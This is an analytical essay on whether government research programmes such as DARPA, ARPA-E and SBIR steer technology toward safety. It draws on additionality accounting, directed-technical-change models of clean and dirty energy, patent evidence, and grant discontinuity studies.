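# Can governments steer technology toward safety? The track record of state-directed research programmes

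## What it means to steer a technology, and how to tell whether a programme did

Governments pay for a large share of the world's research. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) puts US federal spending on research and development at roughly $150 billion a year. Much of that money buys technology that is faster, cheaper or more powerful. Some of it pays for safety research, which aims to reduce the harm a technology can do, by accident or misuse. Such research has produced reactor fuel that withstands overheating and, under a Pentagon programme called HACMS, software that engineers could prove free of certain faults.

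Those who fund a research programme eventually want to know whether it gave people a safer technology or paid for work that firms and universities would have done anyway.

### Speeding up and steering

Steering a technology means changing which version of it people develop and use, rather than speeding up all of it. Most lithium-ion batteries, for example, contain a flammable liquid. A government that doubles every battery laboratory's budget increases the total amount of research and will probably get better batteries sooner, but it isn't steering, because each battery will have much the same fire hazard. If the government instead funds work on batteries with a liquid that does not burn, it changes the mix of research. If carmakers then use those batteries, the technology in use changes as well.

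Steering a technology can mean directing it toward any aim, and safety is only one. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask how to guide innovation so that it raises demand for labour and creates better-paid jobs. The European Commission (2024) uses the term "directionality" for any policy that encourages innovation in a specific direction.

Evidence that research spending pays off in general does not show whether it steers technology. Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026), in *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, studied American public research spending from 1947 to 2018 and found strong, persistent gains in economic activity. A programme could produce such gains without making anything safer, and could even do harm. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a world in which scientific progress eventually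 opens a "time of perils", with some risk of catastrophe each year. More science brings that period forward. Better scientific institutions might lower the yearly risk by tilting progress toward defensive technologies and helping governments respond to new biological threats, but the paper concludes that this probably makes little difference to its totals. A programme that pays only for vaccines or early detection of outbreaks acts on the yearly risk more directly than such general improvements do.

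### How a state acts on research

With an open grant, scientists propose whatever they find promising and reviewers pick the best proposals, so the state increases the total amount of research but mostly leaves the choice of topics to the scientists. A targeted call names the subject in advance. A mission organises a whole programme across disciplines to meet a goal for society by a set date. A government can also create demand for a technology by buying it, subsidising it or writing rules that require it. Economists call this demand pull, and call paying for the research technology push. A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a programme's budget for work on that programme's risks.

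Clancy and colleagues suggest that officials choosing among funding tools ask whether they can describe the work, specify what would count as success, and identify the people best able to do it. In safety research, success is often hard to specify. A buyer can ask for a battery cell that does not ignite when a nail goes through it, but nobody can specify a lower chance of an engineered pandemic that precisely. This makes prizes and purchase promises hard to use and leaves officials with grants and close supervision.

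Close supervision is central to the ARPA model, named after the American defence agency that began it. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies four features of the model. The agency is flexible, because it reports directly to the top of its department, hires outside civil service rules and can sign contracts quickly. Programme managers, who come from universities, industry or government for three to five years, design their own programmes. They choose projects at their own discretion. They also manage those projects actively, using quarterly reports and technical milestones, and may stop a team that misses its milestones.

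At ARPA-E, DARPA's counterpart for energy, a manager may spend up to 18 months of a 36-month contract designing a single programme, which might then fund ten teams at $3 million each. Outside experts score the proposals, but managers don't have to follow the scores. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if managers had chosen proposals by average score alone.

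Most public funders leave scientists to run their own projects, which has considerable advantages for discovery. Azoulay and colleagues note that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that lets them change direction as they like, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had pre-defined aims. The ARPA model is attractive for steering because it gives the funder control. Fuchs, in *ARPA*, a set of lecture slides, quotes a DARPA manager who imposed one condition on every team: they had to develop their devices in a process compatible with silicon CMOS, the standard way of making chips. That ruled out versions of the technology that the rest of the industry could not have used.

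Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits only missions with quantifiable goals and trackable progress, and they doubt that "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain" qualifies. Many safety goals seem similarly hard to quantify and track. Specifying research topics too tightly can also fail. Economists reported at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference that US Air Force research contracts on open topics raised venture funding and patenting, while contracts on conventional, pre-specified topics did neither.

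Four bodies come up again and again in this field:

- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, with about $3 billion a year and roughly 100 programme managers in 2018.
- ARPA-E applies the same model to energy; Congress authorised it in 2007 and first funded it in 2009.
- ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body, created by an Act of Parliament in 2022, that borrows heavily from DARPA.
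- The EU missions are five programmes that the European Union launched in 2021, with goals for 2030 on cancer, climate adaptation, oceans and waters, climate-neutral cities and soil.

### What the money added

To judge any of these, an evaluator needs a counterfactual: what would have happened without the programme. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the public money. Officials usually reach it by correcting a gross figure down to a net one, as in Scottish Enterprise's *Appraisal and evaluation guidance* (2024). For safety research the sum is:

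*net additional safety work = work funded − work that would have happened anyway − safety work displaced elsewhere + work induced in others*

Suppose a government spends 100 million on battery safety. Of this, 40 million covers work that manufacturers would have paid for themselves. Evaluators call this deadweight, and economists call it crowding out when, as here, public money replaces private money for the same work. Another 30 million pays chemists who leave other safety projects, which then stall, an effect called displacement. Other laboratories see the results and start 10 million of their own safety work, which is a spillover. The net addition is 100 − 40 − 30 + 10, or 40 million.

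A minister who announces 100 million overstates the gain two and a half times. An evaluator who works out, quite correctly, what the funded teams would have done without the grant arrives at 60 million and is still too high by half, because the stalled projects belonged to somebody else. (Chemists who leave cancer research for battery safety are a loss too, but a loss of cancer research, so they stay out of this particular sum.)

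*Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (2009), a consultants' report for the British Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, pooled 286 evaluations of regional development schemes. On average, 43 percent of a scheme's output would have happened anyway (deadweight), and displacement was 29.6 percent. If the displacement applies to what remains after deadweight, about 40 percent of the output was additional, before any allowance for induced activity. For schemes that promoted science, R&D and innovation, deadweight averaged 49.1 percent and displacement 24.5 percent, which leaves about 38 percent. But individual estimates of deadweight ran from zero to 98 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any one scheme. More recent evidence on research grants is more favourable. LISER's policy brief *Scarce funds infinite ideas* (2026) calls a grant largely wasted if the firm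 would have financed the project anyway, but it cites studies from Belgium, Germany and Switzerland in which public support raised firms' research spending, especially under targeted schemes.

The British figures mostly concern jobs, and the consultants counted displacement only among firms competing for customers. They note that hardly anyone researches displacement in the labour market. For safety research, this is the most important gap, because a new field may have few people able to do the work, and a new programme will hire them from existing programmes. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, still treats displacement as geographic, with gains in one place offset by losses nearby. When a research programme displaces work, the losses fall on neighbouring subjects.

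Relabelling means describing existing work in a funder's preferred words without changing the work. It makes the first term of the sum, "work funded", inaccurate, because the work doesn't match its label. China once offered large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* estimates from tax records that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 percent of the research spending that firms reported.

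Scientists can also relabel their work, and this is surprisingly hard to detect. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines the reverse case, pressure to avoid a subject. In early 2025 the press published lists of words that US agencies were flagging in research documents. Afterwards, economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely than other American economists to use a flagged word in the context of gender, race or the environment. About half of the fall came from papers whose central question concerned those subjects, which suggests that some economists changed their research and not only their vocabulary. But the test still relies on the flagged words, so a paper that kept its question and changed its terms could also drop out of the count.

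### Why the mix matters

Even a programme that adds to safety work can move a technology less than it appears to, because safety research has spillovers into capability work, which makes the technology more powerful. A battery cell that does not catch fire, for instance, lets carmakers build denser packs. Suppose safety work on a technology stands at 10 and capability work at 100, a ratio of 0.10. If a programme adds 5 to safety, an evaluator who counts only that addition will report a ratio of 0.15. If the programme also adds 20 to capability work, the ratio is 15 to 120, or 0.125, and the real gain is half the reported one.

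The ratio rises only when safety work grows by a larger percentage than capability work. Here safety grew by 50 percent and capability by 20. If the spillover had been 50 instead of 20, the ratio would not have changed. If the 5 units had come out of capability work, with no spillover, the ratio would have reached 15 to 95, or about 0.16. The result therefore depends on where the people and money come from, as well as on the amount.

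Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works this through for an AI laboratory that starts from the same ratio, with 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent serving customers. Taking extra safety computing from the customers' share doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each one. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the split before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. These results come from a scenario with assumed risks, not from real-world measurements, but they show the same problem as the arithmetic.

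People can still disagree about what determines harm. If harm depends on the balance between safety and capability, a move from 0.10 to 0.125 is an improvement. If it depends mainly on how soon a dangerous capability exists, 20 extra units of capability work may do more harm than 5 extra units of safety work can offset. Both views are reasonable, and which is right probably varies by technology.

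### From money to fewer harms

A safety programme succeeds only if several things happen in turn: money must reach the subject, people must take up the work, the work must produce results, makers and users outside the programme must adopt those results, and harm must fall. If a ministry funds excellent non-flammable battery cells but no carmaker buys them, the number of fires will not change.

Evidence differs in how far along this chain it goes. The table runs from the shortest coverage to the longest.

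| Kind of evidence | Links it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending audits | Money | Relabelled work can pass |
| Studies of researchers' response to targeted money | Money, people | New words can look like new subjects |
| Official evaluations | Money, people, early results | They often come too soon, as with the EU missions |
| Before-and-after studies | Money, people, results | Other things changed at the same time |
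| Comparisons of funded and rejected applicants | Money, people, results, sometimes adoption | They miss displacement outside the group |
| Case histories | Money to adoption, occasionally harm | Someone chose the case, and there is no counterfactual |
| Economic models | The whole chain | The modeller assumes the links |

The evidence that reaches furthest along the chain from funding to safety is seldom the most trustworthy, and the best methods for establishing cause apply to the middle of that chain. Regression discontinuity compares applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off, who are otherwise alike. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to show that grants helped firms through the money itself and not through the prestige of winning. But a benefit to firms does not show that accidents fell. Even on the earlier question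 of whether funding changes what scientists study, there has been little causal evidence, most of it from health research, according to *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*.

The last link is hard to establish when disasters are rare. Suppose a disaster strikes on average once in 20 years, and a programme halves the risk. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 78 percent with the programme and about 61 percent without it, so a decade without one is very weak evidence that the programme worked. Common harms, such as battery fires, happen often enough to count, but an evaluator still has to separate the programme's effect from the effects of new regulations, better chargers and everything else that changed.

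### Lists of famous successes

Advocates of state-directed research tend to argue from examples, mostly DARPA projects such as the internet, GPS receivers and stealth aircraft. These examples are weak evidence because funders pick strong teams and promising subjects, which would have done better than average even without help (selection bias), and because people remember the programmes that worked (survivorship bias).

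DARPA's failures are on record. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019) describes Project AGILE, a decade-long classified programme supporting the Vietnam War, whose work included the defoliant Agent Orange. A former director of the agency called the programme "an abysmal failure, a glorious failure". The Future Combat System, a robotics programme that DARPA began with the Army at the end of the 1990s, cost about $20 billion before the Secretary of Defense cancelled it.

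Failures do not show that the agency is ineffective either. Azoulay and colleagues observe that the returns to innovation are so skewed that one success can justify many failures, and that nobody can measure the rate of one-in-a-thousand ideas in the time politicians have to decide on a budget. A fair test would cover the whole portfolio and estimate how much later each success would have come without DARPA. Hardly anyone has been able to attempt this. As far as Azoulay and colleagues knew in 2018, only two academic researchers had ever had inside access to DARPA's archives.

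Safety research is also subject to the opposite bias. Its successes are easy to overlook because its best result is an event that does not occur. DARPA's three original assignments were space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear weapons tests. The volume by Bonvillian and colleagues opens with a list of breakthroughs that includes voice recognition and unmanned aircraft but not test detection.

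## What economic models predict about temporary public support

Economists can use a model to compare the same economy with and without a research programme, whereas a case history of DARPA cannot show what would have happened without the agency. They can also test whether public funding could eventually end. The most developed models of this kind cover clean and polluting energy. In these models, a subsidy for clean research can sometimes achieve its aim in a few decades and then end, provided the clean technology can replace the polluting one.

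### How scientists choose between two technologies

In the theory of directed technical change, inventors pursue profit, so anything that changes profits also changes which technologies improve. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces. The price effect draws inventors toward technologies that use scarce inputs, because goods made with those inputs sell for more. The market size effect draws them toward technologies that use abundant inputs, because more people will use the invention.

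Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied this to climate policy. Their imaginary economy makes everything from a clean input and a dirty input, such as solar and coal power, and each input needs workers and machines. In every period each scientist chooses one of the two sectors, tries to improve a machine there and, if successful, earns a patent for one period. The scientist compares the expected profits:

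*Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)*

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty, and the symbols mean the following:

- Π is the profit a scientist can expect from working in that sector.
- η is the chance that the work succeeds.
- p is the price of the input.
- L is the number of workers in the sector, and so the size of the market for its machines.
- A is the average quality of the sector's machines at the end of the previous period. It measures accumulated knowledge, and it matters because each success improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, which is worth more on a good machine.
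- α is the share of income that goes to machines, about one third.

The price and knowledge terms roughly cancel. Workers move between sectors until wages are equal, which raises the price of whatever the less productive machines make. If clean machines are 60 percent as productive as dirty ones, the price term is about 1/0.6 and the knowledge term is 0.6, so their product is about 1. That leaves the market size term, which is Ac/Ad raised to the power (1−α)(ε−1).

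Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers swap one input for the other. If ε is 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of the dirty input cuts its relative use by about 3 percent. When ε is above 1, the power is positive and scientists prefer whichever technology is already ahead. Without government intervention, they keep improving the dirty machines for ever because of path dependence, meaning that past work on those machines has made further work on them more profitable.

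### When the subsidy can end

If the government subsidises the profits from clean research enough that every scientist chooses it, clean machines improve while dirty ones do not, and the clean technology catches up. Once it is far enough ahead, scientists keep working on it without the subsidy.

Whether pollution then falls depends on whether ε is above 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. Above that threshold the inputs are strong substitutes, and buyers leave the dirty input so fast that its output shrinks. Between 1 and 1.5 they are weak substitutes. Scientists still move to the clean technology for good, but as the economy grows richer the dirty input becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so firms make more of it even though nobody is improving the machines used to make it. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that government intervention must be permanent when the inputs are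 weak substitutes, and paying for clean research isn't enough. The best policy in their model eventually drops the research subsidy in both cases, but it can also drop the tax on the dirty input only if the inputs are strong substitutes.

A small simulation with their equations shows the difference. Each period lasts five years, and a technology improves by 10 percent in a period when all scientists work on it, close to the growth rate the economists assumed. The dirty technology starts at 100 and the clean one at 60. ε is 2.5 for strong substitutes and 1.25 for weak ones. The table shows the results after 60 years.

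| Inputs | Subsidy for clean research | Clean technology | Dirty technology | Dirty output (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | None | 60 | 314 | 382 |
| Strong substitutes | First 20 years | 88 | 214 | 233 |
| Strong substitutes | First 30 years | 188 | 100 | 68 |
| Weak substitutes | None | 60 | 314 | 288 |
| Weak substitutes | First 30 years | 151 | 126 | 133 |
| Weak substitutes | All 60 years | 188 | 100 | 110 |

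With strong substitutes, the profit ratio in this example is Ac/Ad, so it starts at 0.6, and the government has to raise clean profits by at least two thirds. The required increase shrinks as the clean technology catches up. By year 25 it is under 4 percent, and by year 30 the clean technology has reached 106 and no longer needs support.

If a government stops its support after 20 years, the clean technology is at 88. All scientists return to dirty machines in the next period, and 20 years later the ratio of clean to dirty technology is back to 0.6. Two periods of support would have made the switch to clean research permanent, with top-ups of only 14 and 4 percent. An evaluation in year 20 would probably be favourable, because the clean technology has improved by almost half. By year 60, dirty output has more than doubled, though without the support it would have nearly quadrupled.

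When clean and dirty goods are weak substitutes, dirty output rises by 10 percent over 60 years even if the subsidy lasts the whole time, and it keeps rising after that.

The prediction therefore depends on ε, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate. They argued that fossil and other fuels should be close substitutes once people can store and transport clean energy well, and tried values of 3 and 10. Clean inputs made up 90 percent of production within 30 years when ε was 10, but took more than a century to reach that share when ε was 3, even if all research switched to clean technology immediately. Delay lets the dirty technology pull further ahead, and in one version of the model, waiting ten years did as much harm as a permanent 8.5 percent cut in consumption.

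The calculations also support combining technology push, such as research subsidies, with demand pull, such as a carbon tax. In one version, a government using only a carbon tax would have to start it 40 times higher than a government that also subsidised clean research.

### Evidence from car makers

The theorists had assumed path dependence, and two of them later helped to test it. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) collected patents from 3,412 firms and individuals in the car industry. They counted only inventions patented at all three main offices (American, European and Japanese), which screens out most trivial ones. That left 6,419 clean patents (for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) and 18,652 dirty ones (for internal combustion engines).

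The economists used fuel prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax. Countries changed their fuel taxes at different times, and car makers depend on different national markets. So the economists calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, weighting countries by where it had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985. They then estimated how each firm's patenting from 1986 to 2005 responded to that price, its own past patents, and the past patents of other firms in the countries where its inventors worked.

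When a firm's fuel price was 10 percent higher, it filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. The fall in dirty patents is the more reliable finding, because under one alternative statistical method the effect on clean patents shrank to a fifth of its size and could have been due to chance.

Firms with 10 percent more past clean patents also filed about 3 percent more new ones, and 10 percent more clean patents among a firm's neighbours added another 2.7 percent. The effect of a firm's own past patents was nearly twice as large for dirty technology, where 10 percent more past patents led to 5.6 percent more new ones. Firms with past dirty patents also filed somewhat more clean patents than firms with few past patents of any kind, a result not expected from the theory.

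These figures support path dependence, but the effects look too small to make a switch to clean technology permanent. If every firm's stock of clean patents were 10 percent larger, the two effects together would raise new clean patenting by less than 6 percent. A lead can sustain itself only if new patenting rises by the full 10 percent. Otherwise it shrinks as old patents lose their value, at a rate Aghion and colleagues put at 20 percent a year. Even these effects may be overstated. A firm whose managers bet on batteries in 1995 would have kept filing battery patents because of that bet, even if the early patents did not make later ones more profitable. However, patents do not record when buyers start to prefer the clean product, which could also help bring about the switch.

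The economists rely on the theory when they assume, in their projection, that clean technology can compete without support once its stock of patents overtakes the dirty stock. This happens well after 2030 if fuel prices stay at their 2005 level, and in 2020 if prices are 40 percent higher.

Public research money did less than fuel prices to increase clean patents. Aghion and colleagues found no detectable effect of government spending on clean-transport research on the number of clean patents. A 10 percent increase in spending was associated with 0.8 percent more "grey" patents, which cover ways to make combustion engines burn less fuel. Their explanation is that most of the money was for fuel efficiency. They designed the study around fuel prices, so this is weaker evidence than the price results, but it suggests that governments got roughly the research they paid for, which was mostly improvements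 to the old technology.

### Safety as a replacement and as an add-on

That distinction matters for safety research, because some safer technologies replace riskier ones. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg calls these substitute technologies and gives the example of the chemicals that replaced those damaging the ozone layer. A battery with a liquid that does not burn or a reactor that cannot overheat would also qualify. If the safer design does the same job about as cheaply, the result for strong substitutes should apply, and public support could be temporary.

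But much safety work leaves the risky product in place. Engineers modify the product, as when they fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks in the 1960s, or add protection around it, as with seat belts and airbags. Acemoglu and colleagues modelled the equivalent for pollution, an economy with one kind of machine that scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. In this model, the subsidy must be permanent. A less polluting machine takes no market away from a rival, so the profit from making it cleaner never grows large enough to sustain the research without the subsidy. The subsidy also slows growth, because scientists who work on pollution are not working on productivity.

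Add-ons can also increase use of the product. Aghion and colleagues expected this of grey patents, since engines that burn less fuel are cheaper to run and people buy more of them. Suppose a safety feature cuts the risk of an accident by 30 percent per mile, and people respond by driving 20 percent more. Accidents then fall by only 16 percent. If people drove 43 percent more, accidents would not fall at all. Makers can also use the improvement for something else. Between 1980 and 2004, according to figures that Aghion and colleagues cite, the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by 6.5 percent and their horsepower by 80 percent.

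Users may also not want the add-on. Sandberg notes that the military was slow to adopt the locks on nuclear weapons, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

The case for permanent subsidy is weaker for the kinds of safety that buyers pay for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to firms that bear costs when the model is unsafe. The developer can charge more for a safer model, so it invests in safety for profit, and competition among its customers generally leads it to invest more. Audits and fines raise the investment further, though they may slow adoption. Public money for this kind of safety would partly replace private money. It would add more where the harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, because nobody in the market pays to protect them.

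The market may not always neglect safety. Gan cites earlier growth models, by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, in which research shifts toward safety as society becomes richer, provided the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. If these models are right, some of the research that a safety programme pays for would have happened later anyway, and the programme makes it happen sooner.

Safety is more closely tied to capability in AI than in cars, because some AI safety research can't begin until the dangerous system exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much of this research consists of evaluating the risks of particular systems. If developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before new ones replace them, so a larger safety budget may not make up for the lost time. Spillovers from safety research into capability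 also matter because, as Gan notes, they change how burdensome a rule is, and therefore which divisions of computing power are feasible for a regulator.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares welfare across scenarios as extreme as human extinction and finds that investment in AI safety and alignment is imperative. This finding does not establish how long the investment must last, which depends on whether safe systems can displace unsafe ones in the market.

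### Putting the protective technology first

Economists who compare clean and dirty energy know which technologies are clean, but a funder of safety research often has to guess which technologies will make people safer. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and other funders change the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. They would delay technologies that increase the risk and bring forward those that reduce it, whether as substitutes, safety features or defences. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

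A subsidy may be useful even if it only delays a dangerous technology, which is a lower standard than the energy model sets. Sandberg takes seriously Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually develop every important capability unless research more or less stops. If that is right, no programme can keep a dangerous technology away for good, but it may still determine whether the vaccine or the engineered virus arrives first. By this standard, the 20-year subsidy in the simulation was a partial success, because it delayed the dirty technology by 20 years.

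Sandbrink and colleagues name two conditions: a funder must be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. The usual objection is that funders cannot meet the first. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth bombers. If Cold War censors could not recognise the military use of this work, a research council is unlikely to do better with early work in biology or computing. The mistake is also easy to make because a single over-optimistic funder can bring a harmful technology forward.

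Sandberg replies that foresight is unreliable in general but quite good in some circumstances. It works when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists, for example, could tell from the energy in a nuclear reaction that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than any other. It also works when a technology improves in small steps, or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. His clearest case is encryption. Quantum computers, once powerful enough, will break nearly all of today's codes, and because cryptographers know this, they are already building codes that resist them.

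The reply is convincing for encryption, but less so where protective and dangerous research use the same experiments. Virologists who make a pathogen more transmissible to study it describe their work as pandemic preparation, while other scientists think it could cause a pandemic. Sandberg accepts that such judgments are least reliable for general-purpose technologies, yet he recommends the approach for AI. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that their two conditions are "sometimes viable".

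A funder can choose work whose safety depends less on predicting how it will be used. Better screening of DNA orders, another of Sandberg's examples, makes it harder to buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen, and it is hard to think of a way to turn that into a weapon. Research on how pathogens spread could help someone make one, even if the research is well intended.

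## Comparisons of funded and rejected applicants

The energy models assume that a research subsidy produces extra research. To test whether real grants do, researchers can compare applicants on either side of a funding cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity.

### First grants to energy start-ups

The United States' Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme requires 11 federal agencies to reserve part of their outside research budgets for small firms. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the Department of Energy's share of the programme, using the department's secret rankings.

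Each year officials write narrow competitions, such as one for solar-powered desalination and another for getting more oil out of tar sands, and about ten firms enter each. Outside experts review the proposals and an official ranks them. A separate office then decides how many awards to give, usually one or two. The ranking official doesn't know that number, and so cannot place a favourite just high enough to win. Winners receive about $150,000 for nine months of work to show that the idea is sound, and can then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million.

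Howell's equation, slightly simplified, is:

*Y = α + τW + f(R) + βY₀ + δ + ε*

- Y is the outcome after the competition, such as whether the firm raised venture capital, and Y₀ is the same outcome before it.
- W is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, so τ is the effect of the grant.
- R is the firm's rank, counted from the cut-off, and f(R) is the gradual change in outcomes with rank that would exist if nobody received a grant.
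- δ is a separate constant for each competition, which means that Howell compares a solar firm only with its direct rivals.
- α is a baseline and ε is everything else.

If a grant makes a difference, outcomes should jump at the funding cut-off, whereas differences in applicant quality alone would make outcomes rise smoothly with rank. Howell's data show such a jump, and apart from it, a firm's rank did not predict its later outcomes.

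An early version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports that a first grant raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 percent to 19 percent, and its chance of earning revenue from 52 percent to 63 percent. In a later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), Howell estimates that the grant raised a firm's patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250 percent, and its number of employees by about 19 percent.

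Suppose the department makes 100 such grants, at a cost of $15 million, and 19 of the winners later raise venture capital. The department could truthfully announce all 19, but ten would have raised it anyway. The grants therefore led to nine more firms raising venture capital, at a cost of about $1.7 million per firm.

It is less clear why such a small grant made such a difference. The explanation that best fits Howell's evidence is that firms spend the first grant on a test or a prototype, which lets investors see whether the technology works. Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm that makes wave-energy generators, won a grant in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. By November it had raised $1.6 million, and its chief executive credited the testing. Investors might instead treat an award as a sign of quality, but Howell doubts this because the department's rankings did not predict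 success, and nearly all of the 30 or so venture capitalists Howell interviewed saw no such signal in the grants. If the grant helped simply by making firms richer, the second grant, which is more than six times larger, should have done more. Its effect on venture capital was tiny or even negative, though Howell could not measure it precisely.

The second grant roughly doubled citation-weighted patents, but it had far less effect per dollar than the first and no detectable effect on jobs, pay or revenue. Few firms compete for second grants, so Howell had to compare winners and losers directly, a method that if anything overstates the grant's effect. Selection explains part of the weak result, since almost 40 percent of first-grant winners never applied for a second, and a disproportionate number of those already had venture capital.

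The firms that gained most were young, had few or no patents, and worked in new markets such as solar and wind rather than coal and gas. They also gained more when private money was scarce. Each earlier award a firm had won cut the effect of the next one on its patents by about 20 percent. Howell recommended moving money from large second grants to more numerous first ones, and from regular winners to newcomers. The limits on grant size have changed little in that direction. According to Issues in Science and Technology (2026), an American policy magazine, they are now $305,000 for a first grant and $2 million for a second, so the second can still be more than six times the first.

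The difference between solar and coal matters for steering because the same grants would probably add more research in solar, where less of the research would have gone ahead without them. However, Howell could not see how firms spent the grants or which technologies their patents covered, so a firm that won money for a safer battery and then patented a more powerful one would count as a success.

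### Narrow topics and open ones

The best test of how closely a government should specify research comes from the US Air Force. For years its small-business competitions named the product it wanted, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The two kinds ran at the same time, with the same scoring and sometimes the same evaluators.

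Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared winners and losers around the cut-off in the Air Force's open and conventional SBIR competitions, among 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award. An open award raised a firm's chance of later winning a defence contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points, of raising venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards raised none of these chances, although they were worth about $150,000 and open awards only about $50,000. But conventional awards did make a firm more likely to win another small-business award. The Air Force regards this as a fault, because some firms live off such awards without selling a product.

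Open competitions attracted different firms, often younger and closer to Silicon Valley, and those firms might have prospered anywhere. Howell and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Open awards still worked for firms that had previously applied to the conventional programme. They also used software to score how specific each conventional topic was, and found that awards on the vaguer topics did increase patenting. Both results suggest that the freedom open competitions gave firms was part of the reason the awards worked.

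*How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, published by Microeconomic Insights, argues that changing how governments buy innovation can dramatically improve results. Congress had already acted on the early signs, and since 2022 has required every part of the Defense Department that runs such a programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

The evidence does not show that states should stop directing research altogether. The Air Force gave up choosing the technology but remained the likely customer, so firms still had to find something it could use. In effect, it steered research through demand instead of by setting topics. This is harder to copy in safety research when the people at risk are not buyers. A firm with a good drone knows who might want it, but a firm with a cheap way to detect a new virus may find no customer, and an open call would probably attract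 few such firms.

A funder can specify a problem without specifying the component that solves it. A call for a battery that survives a nail test, for example, sets a direction but leaves the chemistry open, whereas a conventional topic left firms little to invent. The energy grants worked well even though their competitions were fairly narrow, though less narrow than the Air Force's. Howell and colleagues suggest that repeat winners may also help to explain the contrast between the two programmes. In 2019 about half of the Energy Department's awardees had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department.

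### How ARPA-E chooses and stops projects

ARPA-E's approach falls between the Air Force's two. In 2010, when a lithium-ion battery system for a car cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour, an ARPA-E manager launched a $35 million programme for batteries that would cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour and store at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram. The manager set the target, and ten teams proposed their own ways to reach it.

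Applicants to ARPA-E first send a short concept paper. Up to the end of 2015, the agency received 10,227 of these and 2,335 full applications, and managers selected on average 24 percent of the full applications. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the agency's internal files to compare managers' choices with reviewers' scores. Between two proposals with the same average score, managers tended to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. They also favoured proposals that reviewers described as "creative". Projects that managers picked despite low scores did as well as the others on short-term measures, so the managers' preference for unusual ideas has not visibly harmed or improved results so far.

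Each quarter, ARPA-E managers rate their projects green, yellow or red. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined these records for *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). About 55 percent of ratings were green and 7 percent red. Managers ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent, fewer than the agency's reputation for stopping projects suggests. They adjusted projects far more often, adding or removing a milestone in at least 45 percent of them. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million.

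In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney report that managers reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that managers cut back produced less than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This could mean that managers identified the weak projects correctly, or that the cuts themselves reduced output.

The committee also compared ARPA-E's results with those of two other parts of the Energy Department: the Office of Science, which funds mostly basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds applied work.

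| Result | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
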